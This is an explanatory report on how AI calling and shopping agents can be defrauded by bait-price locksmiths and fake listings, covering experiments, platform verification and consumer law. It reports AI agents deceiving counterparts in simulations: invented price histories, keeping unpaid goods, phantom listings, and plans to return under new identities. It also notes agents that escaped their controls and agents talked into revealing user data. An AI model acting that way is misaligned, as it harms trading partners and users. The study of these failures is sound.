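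The harmful request typically came in the second or third exchange, once the two agents were cooperating, and often mentioned a "standard protocol" or something similar. A locksmith's dispatcher could likewise claim that taking card details in advance is standard. Gomaa and colleagues gave the assistants no means of checking such claims, so the results are a fair guide to a phone call, where the agent usually can't check them either. But their assistants could read the user's whole inbox, while an agent that knows only the address and the type of lock can reveal much less.

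Tests of haggling over a price gave a more reassuring result. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model bargain over groceries such as a kilo of rice. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum. For up to six rounds, each side named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price reached the seller's, the deal closed at the midpoint. The researchers tested five models and varied who knew the other side's limit.

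When the seller knew the buyer's limit but the buyer didn't know the seller's, the buyer still captured between 58% and 70% of the gap between the two limits. The sellers tried to mislead the buyers, but their lies gained them little. An AI judge scored the sellers about 1.1 out of 4 for honesty and the buyers about 2.4 out of 4 for credulity, where 2 is neutral. Buyers who didn't know the seller's minimum opened with very low offers, and sellers who knew that a deal was possible tended to give way.

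This seems to conflict with the finding from German repair shops, where telling the shop that the customer would pay up to €200 roughly doubled the bill. The difference is probably that the price of rice was final once both sides agreed, while a repair shop decides the bill after doing the work. A locksmith who quotes a bait price also decides the bill afterward, so an agent that haggles well over the phone may lower the quote without lowering the final bill.

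The sellers were also ordinary models that nobody had trained to cheat. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible as a seller, it became less honest. In one version the average price was above the buyer's maximum, so buyers lost money by dealing at all. *EvoEmo* (2025) reports similar dishonesty in sellers optimised for price, including white lies about another interested buyer. Neither study rewarded lying directly. Real scam call centres have years of practice, so the trained sellers are probably a better comparison than the ordinary models.

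Newer models have faced dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a year. The agent has to find suppliers and negotiate with them, and some are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Futurism reported that GPT-5.1, an older model, did poorly partly because it trusted suppliers too much, and that it once paid one before receiving an order specification. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 from a start of $500, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

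The balance also reflects pricing and stock control, so a higher balance doesn't prove that a model is harder to cheat. A vending business can also drop a bad supplier and recover over the rest of the year, while a locked-out user hires only one locksmith. In the same tests, models also did the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Honest tradespeople may come to distrust AI callers for good reason.

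People can still talk an agent into a terrible deal outside a simulation. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) recounts how Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. That agent was selling rather than buying, and the journalists were unusually determined customers.

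### The argument that agents are easier to cheat

Part of the argument that fraudsters will find agents easier to cheat than people is that there are few models. Faisal reports that Google used to train separate dialogue models for different kinds of call but now runs its whole calling system on Gemini 4. A lie that works on one call therefore has a good chance of working on the next. No one has measured this for phone calls, but the experiments on text support it, because each model tends to repeat its preferences from one trial to the next. They also show large differences between models, so a trick that works on one company's agent may fail on another's.

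That still helps the fraudster. Suppose a lie works on one person in ten and on one brand of agent in ten. The average success rate is the same, but it's easier to find out in advance which brand will believe the lie than which person will. If an agent announces itself, the fraudster can more easily tell when to use the lie.

The argument also assumes that agents follow rules a fraudster can learn. The lowest-quote agent is an extreme example, and real models show milder versions. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models mostly stuck to their own negotiating styles. For example, GPT-4.1-mini rarely adapted to the situation, and GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured the buyer. These are small models from before 2026, and newer ones may adapt better. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, every model that could complete purchases favoured the first offer it received, a habit a fraudster could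 easily exploit.

In the last step, one successful attack reaches many users. The number of possible victims is growing now that Tasks is free. Fake listings have always reached many people at once, but the new danger is that the same words would win the agent's comparison nearly every time. There are cases of one planted phone number reaching many people through AI answers, but none so far of a bait price doing so through a calling agent. A scam that requires a home visit also needs a worker within driving distance, so it can't grow as easily as a fake online shop.

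Even if all of this is true, it shows only that agents can be cheated in bulk. To show that agents are easier to cheat than people, researchers have to test people the same way, and few have. Cherep and colleagues made this comparison for cues, and about half of the models they tested responded to the cues less than people did.

### The argument that agents are harder to cheat

Agents are patient. Google's caller, for example, already waits on hold and rings businesses in parallel. Whether this protects the user depends on what the agent does with the extra time. If it collects more quotes and then takes the lowest, the risk goes up. Stubborn buyers did well in the grocery experiment, but they were negotiating a price that the seller had to honour.

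An agent could also cross-check listings in a few seconds by comparing the phone number on each with the one on the firm's website, looking for a licence, and checking whether three of the five "local" firms share an address. The evidence that agents do this without being told is weak. Most models in the marketplace contacted only a few businesses even when they had a hundred to choose from. Specific instructions can help a lot, as Zendel and colleagues found with their rule for unconfirmed safety warnings, but nobody has tested a similar rule on phone quotes.

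The two arguments are partly about different agents. An agent that rings five locksmiths and hires the cheapest is probably easier to cheat than a person who rings only one. But most people who are locked out are probably easier to cheat than an agent that compares quotes with the normal price of a lockout, asks every firm for a total price and treats a £39 quote as a warning. The same model could behave either way, depending on its instructions.

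The best hope for agents is central correction. When a person pays a £726 bill, the lesson helps one household, perhaps a few years later. If an agent's operator learned of the same bill, it could stop the agent from recommending the firm to anyone by that evening. But one attack can also reach many users, so the outcome depends on whether the fraudster or the operator learns faster.

At present the fraudster has the advantage because he sees every bill. The operator sees only that its agent made a call, got a low quote and booked a visit within the hour, which looks like a success. The customer pays at the door, outside the operator's systems, and is more likely to complain to the locksmith or the bank than to an app. Operators could ask users the next morning what they paid and compare the answer with the quote, but none is known to do this.

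## How platforms check businesses and sellers

A company that runs a booking agent rarely learns what happened when the tradesperson arrived, so it relies on checks a platform made beforehand. These checks can establish that a business exists, that the person running its account controls the business, that it has the licence and insurance its work requires, and that it treats customers honestly. Proof of one is weak evidence for the others. For example, a locksmith who quotes £39 and charges £726 may have a real business, manage his own listing and hold a valid licence.

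Google's checks matter most here, because Google makes most of the agents that phone local businesses.

| Google's measure | Business exists | Account holder controls it | Licensed and insured | Treats customers honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by phone, text or email | No | Only the phone line or mailbox | No | No |
| Video recording or live video call | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Alerts about edits | No | Helps the owner keep control | No | No |
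| Removal of spam reviews | No | No | No | Indirectly |
| Screening for Local Services Ads | Yes | Yes | Yes, where required | Slightly, through court records |
| Advanced Verification | Yes | Yes | Licence, where required | Partly, through rules on advertised prices |

### Existence and control

A code sent to a phone shows only that somebody answers that number, so a call centre can pass this check as easily as a real locksmith. Video verification requires more evidence. According to Google's *Verify your business with a video recording*, the owner must record at least 30 seconds of continuous video, live, through the business profile on a phone. A shop's video must also show a permanent sign with the correct business name.

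A locksmith or plumber who travels to customers has no shopfront to film, so Google asks for video of street signs or landmarks near the business address, tools of the trade, and proof of management, such as unlocking a branded van or showing an invoice in the firm's name. This check is harder to fake in bulk than the old postcard check because every listing needs its own recording. But it works least well in the trades with the most fraud, because a dishonest locksmith has real tools and a real van, and the video doesn't show how many other names he trades under.

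The listing doesn't appear to show which check the business passed, so an agent can't give more weight to a business verified by video than to one verified by text message.

An honest owner can also lose control of a listing later if someone else changes it. Google may ask for a new verification after important details change. Since April 2026, it has also emailed verified, active owners about important suggested edits before they go live (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*). Such an alert might have prevented the change in Mike Blumenthal's 2024 test, in which Google changed a phone number without telling the account's owner. Alerts don't help if a business never claimed its listing or if the owner is the fraudster.

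### What the enforcement figures measure

Samantaray, who manages user contributions at Google, also gave the company's latest totals. In 2025 Google:

- blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews that broke its rules, and published more than 1 billion
- blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits
- removed more than 13 million fake business profiles
- restricted posting by more than 782,000 accounts.

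If the two review figures don't overlap, Google rejected a little under a quarter of all reviews. Users suggested 80 million updates that year, but Samantaray did not say whether these included the 79 million blocked edits, so Google may have blocked about half of all suggestions or nearly all of them.

The number of removals equals the number of fakes multiplied by the share Google catches, but outsiders know only the number of removals. Thirteen million removals could mean that Google caught 93% of 14 million fakes and left 1 million on the map, or that it caught half of 26 million and left 13 million. For 2018, Google said that it had removed over 90% of fakes before any user saw them. The 2025 announcement gives no such share, so it doesn't show how many fake listings the public saw.

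Google also described a new response to extortionists who post fake one-star reviews and demand payment to remove them. When reviews surge, Google will delete the spam, pause new reviews, alert the owner and put a notice on the profile. This should help against a sudden attack, but a seller who buys three five-star reviews a week won't trigger it because there is no surge. A pause also stops honest customers from posting warnings, so an agent that sees the notice should treat the rating as out of date.

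Google could now label reviews from customers who booked through Ask Maps or Tasks, but it has announced no such label. Expedia took a similar approach when it limited hotel reviews to its own customers.

Platforms also remove a lot of material after legal complaints. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) counts 935,387 notices about allegedly illegal content on Maps in the first half of 2025. All but about 4,600 alleged defamation. Google processed 616,632 of the notices automatically, and took 919,363 actions because it judged content illegal. Complaints evidently often work, although these figures don't give a success rate because one notice can lead to several actions.

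The figures don't separate reviews from other content, though reviews are the most likely target of a defamation complaint. A dishonest firm could file such a complaint to remove a truthful warning. According to Google's *Defamation Removal Notices in Germany*, a business's profile in Germany shows roughly how many reviews Google has removed after defamation complaints, in bands from one to more than 250. The notice doesn't affect ranking, but an agent could still use it, since a 4.9-star average means less if 200 reviews have been removed.

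### Licence, insurance and background checks

Google checks licences and insurance mainly for businesses that buy its Local Services Ads. According to Google's *Understand the screening and verification process*, the checks vary by trade and place. Google compares licences with state or national databases, but businesses vouch for their own city and county licences. Outside firms search criminal records and check the company itself for civil court judgments and liens. Of all these checks, the civil court records come closest to showing how a business has treated its customers, but the results stay confidential between the business and the firm that ran the search.

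Google's *Business screening and verification requirements* sets out the American rules for each trade. All five trades below need general and professional liability insurance, and state licences where applicable.

| Trade | Background check on firm and owner | Background check on workers | Advanced Verification | Minimum reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locksmith | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Garage doors | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
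| Heating and cooling | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Plumbing | Some applicants | Unclear | No | 3 |
| Towing | Some applicants | Not listed | No | 1 |

The plumbing entry contradicts itself. Its introduction promises background checks on the workers, but the list of requirements below contains none.

Where Google does check workers, the rule covers subcontractors as well as employees, which matters because the worker sent in a locksmith scam is usually a subcontractor. But Google relies on the business to supply the names, and a call centre that finds a worker after taking the booking may not have listed him. Large companies can run their own checks if they have at least ten locations and either 250 employees or more than $50 million in annual revenue, according to Google's *About the Local Services Ads Equivalency Program*.

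Google also lets some businesses advertise before it finishes screening them. Some American applicants can get the "Google Verified" badge quickly after an initial risk assessment and then have 14 days to complete the remaining checks. *Google Local Service Ads Pre-Badge Ads & Expansion Of Verticals* (Search Engine Roundtable, August 2026) reported that businesses could start receiving customers after preliminary checks, without the badge. Google excluded locksmiths, garage-door firms and health care from this option, but not plumbers. Car businesses, probably including towing companies, can't get the badge. An agent should therefore look for the badge and the list of checks beside it, and not rely on the ad alone.

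Google uses "verified" in two ways. A verified Business Profile has passed something like the phone or video check, while the Google Verified badge also covers the advertising checks. Gemini's Tasks may call only verified American businesses. This probably refers to the profile, in which case being verified doesn't show that a business has a licence.

In the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built, a "Sponsored" label slightly lowered a product's chance of being chosen. Distrust of advertising makes sense for headphones, but Google checks American locksmiths more thoroughly for ads than for free listings. An agent that skips ads would miss the locksmiths that have passed these extra checks.

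In 2017, Google stopped requiring Advanced Verification, its strictest check, for free listings in San Diego and Los Angeles, according to the local-search blog *Understanding Google My Business & Local Search* (2017). Google said behind-the-scenes methods could deal with spam while burdening merchants less. It kept the check for advertisers, so a fraudster can avoid it by not buying ads.

### Rules against bait prices

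Google's Advanced Verification now applies to locksmiths who advertise in the United States and Canada, and to American garage-door firms. Google reviews public records and interviews the owner by video. The process takes six to eight weeks, according to Google's *About Advanced Verification*.

It also comes with rules against bait prices. Google bans call-out fees and starting prices from these businesses' text ads, along with promises of fast arrival that they can't always keep. Any price they show customers must include all fees and taxes. If the price varies, they must give a range from the lowest to the highest total a customer can expect to pay. These rules would forbid advertising a lockout "from £39", but they don't cover Britain, where the Somerset couple found that price.

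Even in America, the rules cover what a firm advertises, and Google doesn't see the bill. A call centre can keep its ads within the rules and still quote $39 over the phone, where a booking agent would hear it. Google says that serious or repeated complaints can lower a Local Services advertiser's ranking, and that it can close the account for egregious conduct. But it won't help settle disputes between customers and businesses.

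Under the old Google Guarantee, Google could, at its discretion, reimburse customers who found a business through Local Services Ads and were unhappy with the work. Google (2025) announced that one badge would replace this scheme and several others. The guarantee ended on 20 October 2025, and the deadline for claims was 7 December. The new badge shows which checks a business passed, but Google no longer reimburses customers who are unhappy with the work.

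### Honest firms that disappear

Stricter enforcement also hurts honest businesses. On 14 November 2024, the profile of a 51-year-old heating and cooling company with more than 750 reviews disappeared from Google. Its owner, Trehy (2024), wrote on Google's help forum that the appeal tool required him to select the profile from a menu that no longer listed it. He estimated that each day off Google could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The post doesn't show whether Google suspended the company or a technical fault deleted the profile.

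Design Powers' *Your Google Business Profile Got Disabled or Suspended. Now What?* describes a clearer case from that autumn, when Google disabled a small firm's profile without warning. Sixty-nine five-star reviews, collected over five years, disappeared with it.

Owners can appeal, but the rules are strict. Google says that outside Britain and the European Economic Area (EEA), an owner who opens the evidence form has 60 minutes to submit it. Businesses in the EEA can also take the dispute to an independent settlement body. Some owners pay for help, and Whitespark's *GBP Reinstatement Service* charges $599 per case. A locksmith who fails Advanced Verification gets one appeal, which typically takes another six to eight weeks.

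These are individual complaints, and Google's 2025 totals don't include the number of profiles it removed by mistake. If even 1% of the 13 million removed profiles had belonged to honest firms, that would be 130,000 businesses. Losing a listing hurts an honest plumber, who usually has only one, more than a fraudster who has hundreds and expects to lose some. A suspended plumber also loses calls from agents that call only verified businesses.

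### Who the merchant is when an agent pays

An agent that buys something online may use a protocol, a shared set of technical rules for exchanging orders and payments, such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. According to Engadget's *Now you can chat with Google Maps to order food, reserve hotels*, Google and its partners are developing a version for food, and Ask Maps launched food ordering through the restaurant-technology companies Toast and Square, with Uber Eats to follow. These companies already have accounts with the restaurants they serve, so they are better placed than the agent to know which business is receiving the order. For hotels, Ask Maps sends the user to a partner's website to book, so the partner has to identify the hotel.

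Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in 2025, deals mainly with authorisation. It uses digital signatures to record what the user allowed the agent to buy and what the merchant agreed to sell. Card networks have their own schemes, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps merchants recognise genuine agents. A signature can show that a particular merchant agreed to a particular order, but a fake shop can sign orders too, so a signature doesn't show that the merchant is honest.

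These systems don't cover payments that customers make at the door on a locksmith's own card reader. The card company knows which account received the money but not what the firm quoted. If a plumber took a deposit through one of these protocols, there would be a record of it, but the final bill could still go through a different account.

### A market with deposits

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different rules make sellers more honest in a simulated market. Ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A seller could make a good product or a poor one and advertise either as good. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and could then leave a positive or negative rating.

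In a second version of the market, a seller could also put down a deposit to back a claim. A buyer who suspected a lie paid $1 to challenge the claim. If it was false, the buyer received the seller's deposit, which was $8 for a product advertised as good.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | $4 | $4 |
| Sells a poor product as poor | $1 | $1 |
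| Sells a poor product as good, with no deposit | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells a poor product as good, then loses the deposit | −$2 | $3 |

Without a deposit, a seller earns $6 by lying and $4 by selling a good product. If buyers challenge a share *p* of lies backed by deposits, the average profit from such a lie is 6 − 8*p* dollars, which is less than $4 when *p* is more than one quarter.

With ratings alone, sellers passed off a poor product as good an average of 45.8 times per run. When they could also offer deposits, this fell to 14.0, even though total sales rose. The share of sales that involved a lie fell from about 13% to 3%. Honest trade became more profitable, and both sellers' profits and buyers' gains increased.

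The experiment didn't test ratings fairly, though. Buyers had enough money to buy every product on offer, and did, so a bad rating didn't reduce a seller's sales. For the same reason, a seller who wanted to lie could have skipped the deposit and still made the sale. Lei and colleagues acknowledged both points. The fall in cheating therefore partly reflects how GPT-4o, a 2024 model, responds to the existence of deposits, and a more calculating seller might have ignored them.

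Ratings have other weaknesses that would remain even in a fairer test. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans, all of them intended to exploit the final rounds, where future ratings would no longer matter. About 63% showed signs of planning to return under a new identity, much as locksmith networks drop a name after it attracts complaints.

The researchers then put the sellers under financial pressure. With deposits in place, sellers told an average of 0.0 lies per run after a rise in platform fees and 1.0 during a debt crisis. Deposits made little difference in a price war, with 8.0 lies per run against 9.8 under ratings alone. But even ratings alone produced fewer lies in the price war than deposits did in the main test, where the average was 14.0. Sellers could message one another only in the pressure tests, so the messages may have affected honesty more than the deposits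 did. Each condition was run only five times, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

A deposit would work better as a guarantee of a locksmith's price than of the quality of the work. The simulated buyers could prove that they had received a poor product, but a locksmith's customer usually can't prove that a lock didn't need drilling. Overcharging is easier to prove, because anyone can compare the bill with a recorded maximum quote. But the deposit would have to be large. In the Somerset case, the bill was at least £526 more than a reputable firm would have charged. If one in four overcharged customers made a claim, the firm would have to lose more than £2,104 per claim to make overcharging unprofitable.

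### Phantom listings in a second-hand market

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated three second-hand markets, in each of which 100 AI agents bought and sold goods for 30 days. The markets ran on different models, and the items came from a public sample of eBay listings. To test each of five models, the researchers copied each market, used the model to run 20 of its agents, and continued the simulation for another week.

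The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. Even so, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through with an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. Much of the problem was sellers promising one item to two buyers. When the researchers gave agents targets and deadlines, attempts to do this rose from 71 to 107. An honest plumber who lets an AI system take bookings could have the same problem if the system promises two customers the same four o'clock visit.

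When the researchers told agents to exploit other traders, the figure rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. The increase varied widely by model. It rose from 15.2% to 16.3% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week, mostly from phantom listings for items the seller had never held.

The platform's own check did little to stop phantom listings. In the original 30-day markets, software compared each listing's title with the seller's inventory and rejected mismatches, but it blocked only 26 of 318 attempts to list an item the seller didn't have. The researchers switched this blocking off for the final week, so the increase in phantom listings doesn't show how well it would have worked against deliberate cheats.

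Buyers who met the seller in person could inspect the item before confirming a deal, but the inspection tool was nearly useless. It returned a quality score stored with the listing, and if the seller had no such item, the software generated a score to match the advertised condition. Of 16,396 inspections, 16,357 matched the seller's description. Google's video check has a similar but milder weakness, since the seller supplies the evidence.

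After the trading ended, Wang and colleagues also recalculated earnings as if every inspection had revealed the truth and every buyer had then refused a bad deal. Sellers told to cheat would have earned $18.18 a week, only 53 cents more than the $17.65 earned under ordinary instructions.

A little direct evidence suggests that accurate inspections would help. In the adversarial runs, 38 inspections happened to return a score below the advertised condition. The buyers cancelled 31 of those deals and completed six. During the final week, the platform also recorded warnings that some sellers' inventories didn't match their listings. It didn't show buyers the warnings, and 843 of the 881 affected deals went through.

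## Consumer law and getting money back

Most of the conduct behind a fake listing or a bait price is already illegal, but it is much less certain that the customer will get any money back. The loss could in principle fall on the fraudster, the platform that carried the listing, the company that runs the booking agent, or the user. The law mostly targets the fraudster, who is the hardest of the four to find.

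### Rules aimed at the fraudster

In 2021 the US Supreme Court held, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the Federal Trade Commission could not win refunds for consumers through the kind of lawsuit it usually brought. The agency can still seek refunds and civil penalties when a company breaks a specific FTC rule. Two relevant rules took effect in 2024.

The FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule took effect on 21 October 2024. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), it bans fake reviews, payment for reviews that express a particular opinion, undisclosed reviews by insiders, review sites that a business controls but presents as independent, suppression of bad reviews, and fake followers or likes. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The Amazon sellers who refunded buyers in return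 for five stars would break this rule even though the purchases were real.

Writing or buying a fake review is itself the offence, so the FTC does not have to prove that anyone believed it. This could matter for reviews that only an AI agent reads. The FTC's general ban on deception covers claims that would mislead a reasonable consumer, so a defendant might argue that no consumer saw the text. That argument looks weak when the agent was choosing on a consumer's behalf, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

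Enforcement began slowly. The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, and in April 2026 it announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement sold as making children taller. In the Premium Home Service case, which followed in May, the FTC alleges that the company used invented five-star reviews to dilute real one-star reviews. A Chicago Sun-Times story reposted on longform.social mentions a heating firm in Oak Park, Illinois, with 19 one-star reviews and 45 glowing ones. If all 45 were fake five-star reviews, they raised the firm's average from 1.0 to 3.8.

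Some of the alleged conduct is too old for the new rule. A reviewer named "Lance Smith" left dozens of similarly worded reviews for electricians in different cities around January 2024, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General sues Illinois-based home services broker for deceiving homeowners* (2026). The federal case therefore also relies on older laws, including the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which bans lying to people to get their financial details. The Department of Justice says the company did this when it misdescribed its fees to get card numbers. The government is asking for refunds as well as penalties, but customers may not realise they are owed one. KARE 11's *Phantom Fixers* reported that internal records showed at least 10,000 customers in Minnesota, many of whom didn't know they had dealt with Premium Home Service.

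The FTC's other rule, on impersonation, took effect in April 2024. It bans falsely posing as a business or a government body, or falsely claiming a connection to one. A scammer who puts his number on a real garage-door firm's listing breaks the rule, and so does a call centre that answers the phone as Emirates. The rule fits an invented locksmith poorly, because there is no real firm to impersonate. That is probably why the FTC's summary of its claims against Premium Home Service doesn't mention the impersonation rule.

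Platforms can sue as well. In June 2023 Google sued Ethan QiQi Hu and two businesses for breach of contract, unfair competition under California law, and false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The complaint, reproduced in Aaron Hall's *Google Maps Fake Listings & Reviews Lawsuit*, links the defendants to more than 350 fake profiles and at least 14,000 fake reviews. Google alleged that they used props to pass its live video checks, and that over 15 days in March 2022 the same tool bench appeared in calls for a garage-door firm in Los Angeles, a tree service in Houston and a plumber in Davis, California.

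The defendants allegedly changed or sold the profiles after they were verified. The profile for a reiki practice in Davis became "Rapid Plumber" 22 days later. Hu offered a plumbing listing in Monterey for $1,000, saying it had brought about 40 calls the month before. At that rate, the listing would cost the buyer $25 a call in the first month and nothing after that. By comparison, locksmiths were paying about $30 for a single ad click in 2016.

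Google asked for an injunction, damages and legal fees, none of which would compensate the people who called. Those callers can't bring the same false-advertising claim, because the Lanham Act protects only commercial interests. An honest plumber who lost work could bring one, but would first have to find out who was behind "Rapid Plumber", as Google did in this case and later in Google v. Asayag.

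Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The ban covers anyone who writes or commissions one, and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. Fines can reach 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British consumer regulator, can impose them without going to court. The Act also requires an advertised price to include every unavoidable charge, which may be more useful than the review ban against a locksmith who advertises "from £39".

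So far the CMA has used these powers mainly against large companies. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) counts 20 investigations since the regime began, with fines of more than £11.8 million and redress of more than £2.3 million since April 2026. The six newest targets include Ryanair, Microsoft and Trainline, but no locksmith or repair firm. Fines based on a percentage of turnover deter an airline but do little to deter a call centre that puts a different company name on each invoice and can abandon any of those companies.

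The European Union has banned fake reviews since 2022. It now plans a Digital Fairness Act against false promotions, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Spider's Web's *Zostały już tylko dwie sztuki?* ("Only two items left?", 2026).

### Platforms and the gap around local services

A platform is easier to find than a fraudster and has more money. But the laws that require platforms to identify sellers mostly cover goods, or sales made on the platform itself.

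| Law | Effect | What it leaves out | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFORM Consumers Act (US, 2023) | Marketplaces must collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of high-volume sellers | Services, used goods and small sellers | Temu paid a $2 million penalty in 2025 |
| Section 230 (US, 1996) | Platforms are generally immune from liability for what others post | A platform's own statements | Locksmiths lost a case against Google in 2019 |
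| Digital Services Act, Article 30 (EU, 2024) | Platforms must identify traders who sell through them and try to check their details | Listings where the sale happens elsewhere, and small platforms | AliExpress gave binding commitments in 2025 |

Under the INFORM Act, a high-volume seller is one with at least 200 sales of new consumer products and $5,000 in revenue through a marketplace over twelve months. The marketplace must suspend sellers who don't supply their details, and must show buyers the name and address of those earning $20,000 or more a year. A shopping agent can therefore rely on some checks when it buys headphones. The Act doesn't protect an agent that finds a plumber on Google Maps, because a repair is not a consumer product and Google Maps does not handle the sale.

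Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's content. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google*, fourteen locksmith companies accused Google, Microsoft and Yahoo of flooding search results with scam locksmiths so that honest ones would have to buy ads. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that Section 230 protected the search companies because the false information came from the scammers, even though the companies had turned the scammers' addresses into pins on a map.

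One argument for this immunity is that if Google had to pay for every false listing, it might remove small firms it couldn't easily check. Honest plumbers already lose their profiles by mistake. But the immunity means that the company best able to detect fake locksmiths bears little of the cost when it misses one.

AI answers may weaken the Section 230 defence, because Google's own model writes an AI Overview, while a search result shows what someone else wrote. During arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230. A model that copies a false phone number from a hacked PDF is a hard case, because the number came from someone else but the statement that it belongs to Emirates may be Google's. The higher courts do not appear to have settled the question.

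European law comes closer to covering local trades. Article 30 of the Digital Services Act applies to services as well as goods, and requires a platform to obtain a trader's identity document, payment account and contact details. This applies only when consumers can make a contract with the trader on the platform. A locksmith's listing with a phone number is probably not covered, since the customer makes the deal by phone. A plumber whom users could book inside Google Maps would more likely be covered, but Ask Maps offers such bookings only in the United States, where Article 30 does not apply.

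In January 2025 Google also promised Britain's CMA that it would put warnings on the profiles of British businesses it caught using fake reviews to raise their ratings. An agent can read these warnings, so they are more useful than a fine that future customers never hear about.

### What the agent's provider owes

When a booking agent sends someone to a scammer, the scammer told the lie, but the agent's provider chose how the agent searches, which quotes it prefers and how it presents the result. As of June 2026, the question of who is liable when an agent harms a consumer was "wide open", according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

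Regulators have since become firmer, at least in principle. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, argued in September that existing law already covers agents and that companies are responsible for them much as they are for any other tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised each task and with what limits. He also notes that Ferguson's FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because possible misuse by others was not enough to make the company liable. These positions suggest that the FTC will pursue a provider for what its own agent does to a user, but not readily for what other people do with its software. The agency has also reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, but it concerns agents that escaped their controls,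 not agents that made poor hiring decisions.

In Britain, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built it. In one example, which is close to a booking agent, a service that uses AI to find the cheapest deals must give accurate results and disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. By that standard, "I found you a trusted locksmith" could mislead a user if the agent had only compared prices. "The lowest of five quotes was £39, and I couldn't confirm any of them" would be safer for the provider and more useful to someone locked out.

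The guidance also binds firms that use AI to answer the phone. If a plumber's AI receptionist promises a visit for £60, the plumber can't refuse to honour that price by blaming the software.

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November 2026. The CMA (2026) announced that day that Meta had made its terms and conditions fairer to consumers after several weeks of talks with the regulator, but it did not say which terms had changed. The CMA wants users to understand the effect of giving an agent more access or autonomy, and says that terms "should not contain surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies". In DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), four British regulators, including the CMA, had already described how existing law applies. Their forum had warned in April that agents blur liability, consent and user control, according to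 MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

The provider is not automatically liable for the user's loss. A British user who pays for an agent could argue that the provider failed to use reasonable care and skill, which the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires of paid services. The user would have to show that a careful provider would have avoided this locksmith. That may become easier as evidence about bait prices accumulates, because a company that knows about the scam and still tells its agent to take the lowest quote would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. If the agent is free, it is less clear that the user has a contract for a service.

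The European Union's new product-liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they might help a user whose agent caused a flood, but they don't cover a user who only paid too much.

### Whether an agent can bind its user

In agency law, one person authorises another to act for them, and the second person's agreements bind the first. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be an agent in that sense. The law generally treats it as the user's tool instead, so the agreements it makes still bind the user.

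Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract even if no individual reviewed its actions. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract is not invalid just because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. Lawmakers wrote both statutes with automated ordering systems in mind, more than twenty years before AI models could phone a business. The statutes may not clearly cover a recorded call, but an oral agreement for a home visit is usually valid without them.

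It is harder to attribute a purchase to the user when the agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a user sets a private limit of £100 and the agent accepts a price of £150. If a human assistant did this, the employer would usually be bound by the deal as long as the seller reasonably believed the assistant had authority, and a court could well treat software the same way. The user's complaint would then be against the agent's provider. Google's calling system avoids some of these disputes by accepting only what the user's brief allows.

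The Uniform Act lets a person undo certain mistakes made while dealing with somebody else's software if it gave them no chance to correct the error. This protects a customer who mistypes an order on a shop's website, but not one whose own agent makes the mistake. The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting offers countries an optional rule that would help. The rule would stop a seller from relying on an automated action that the user had no reason to expect, if the seller knew or should have known that it was unexpected.

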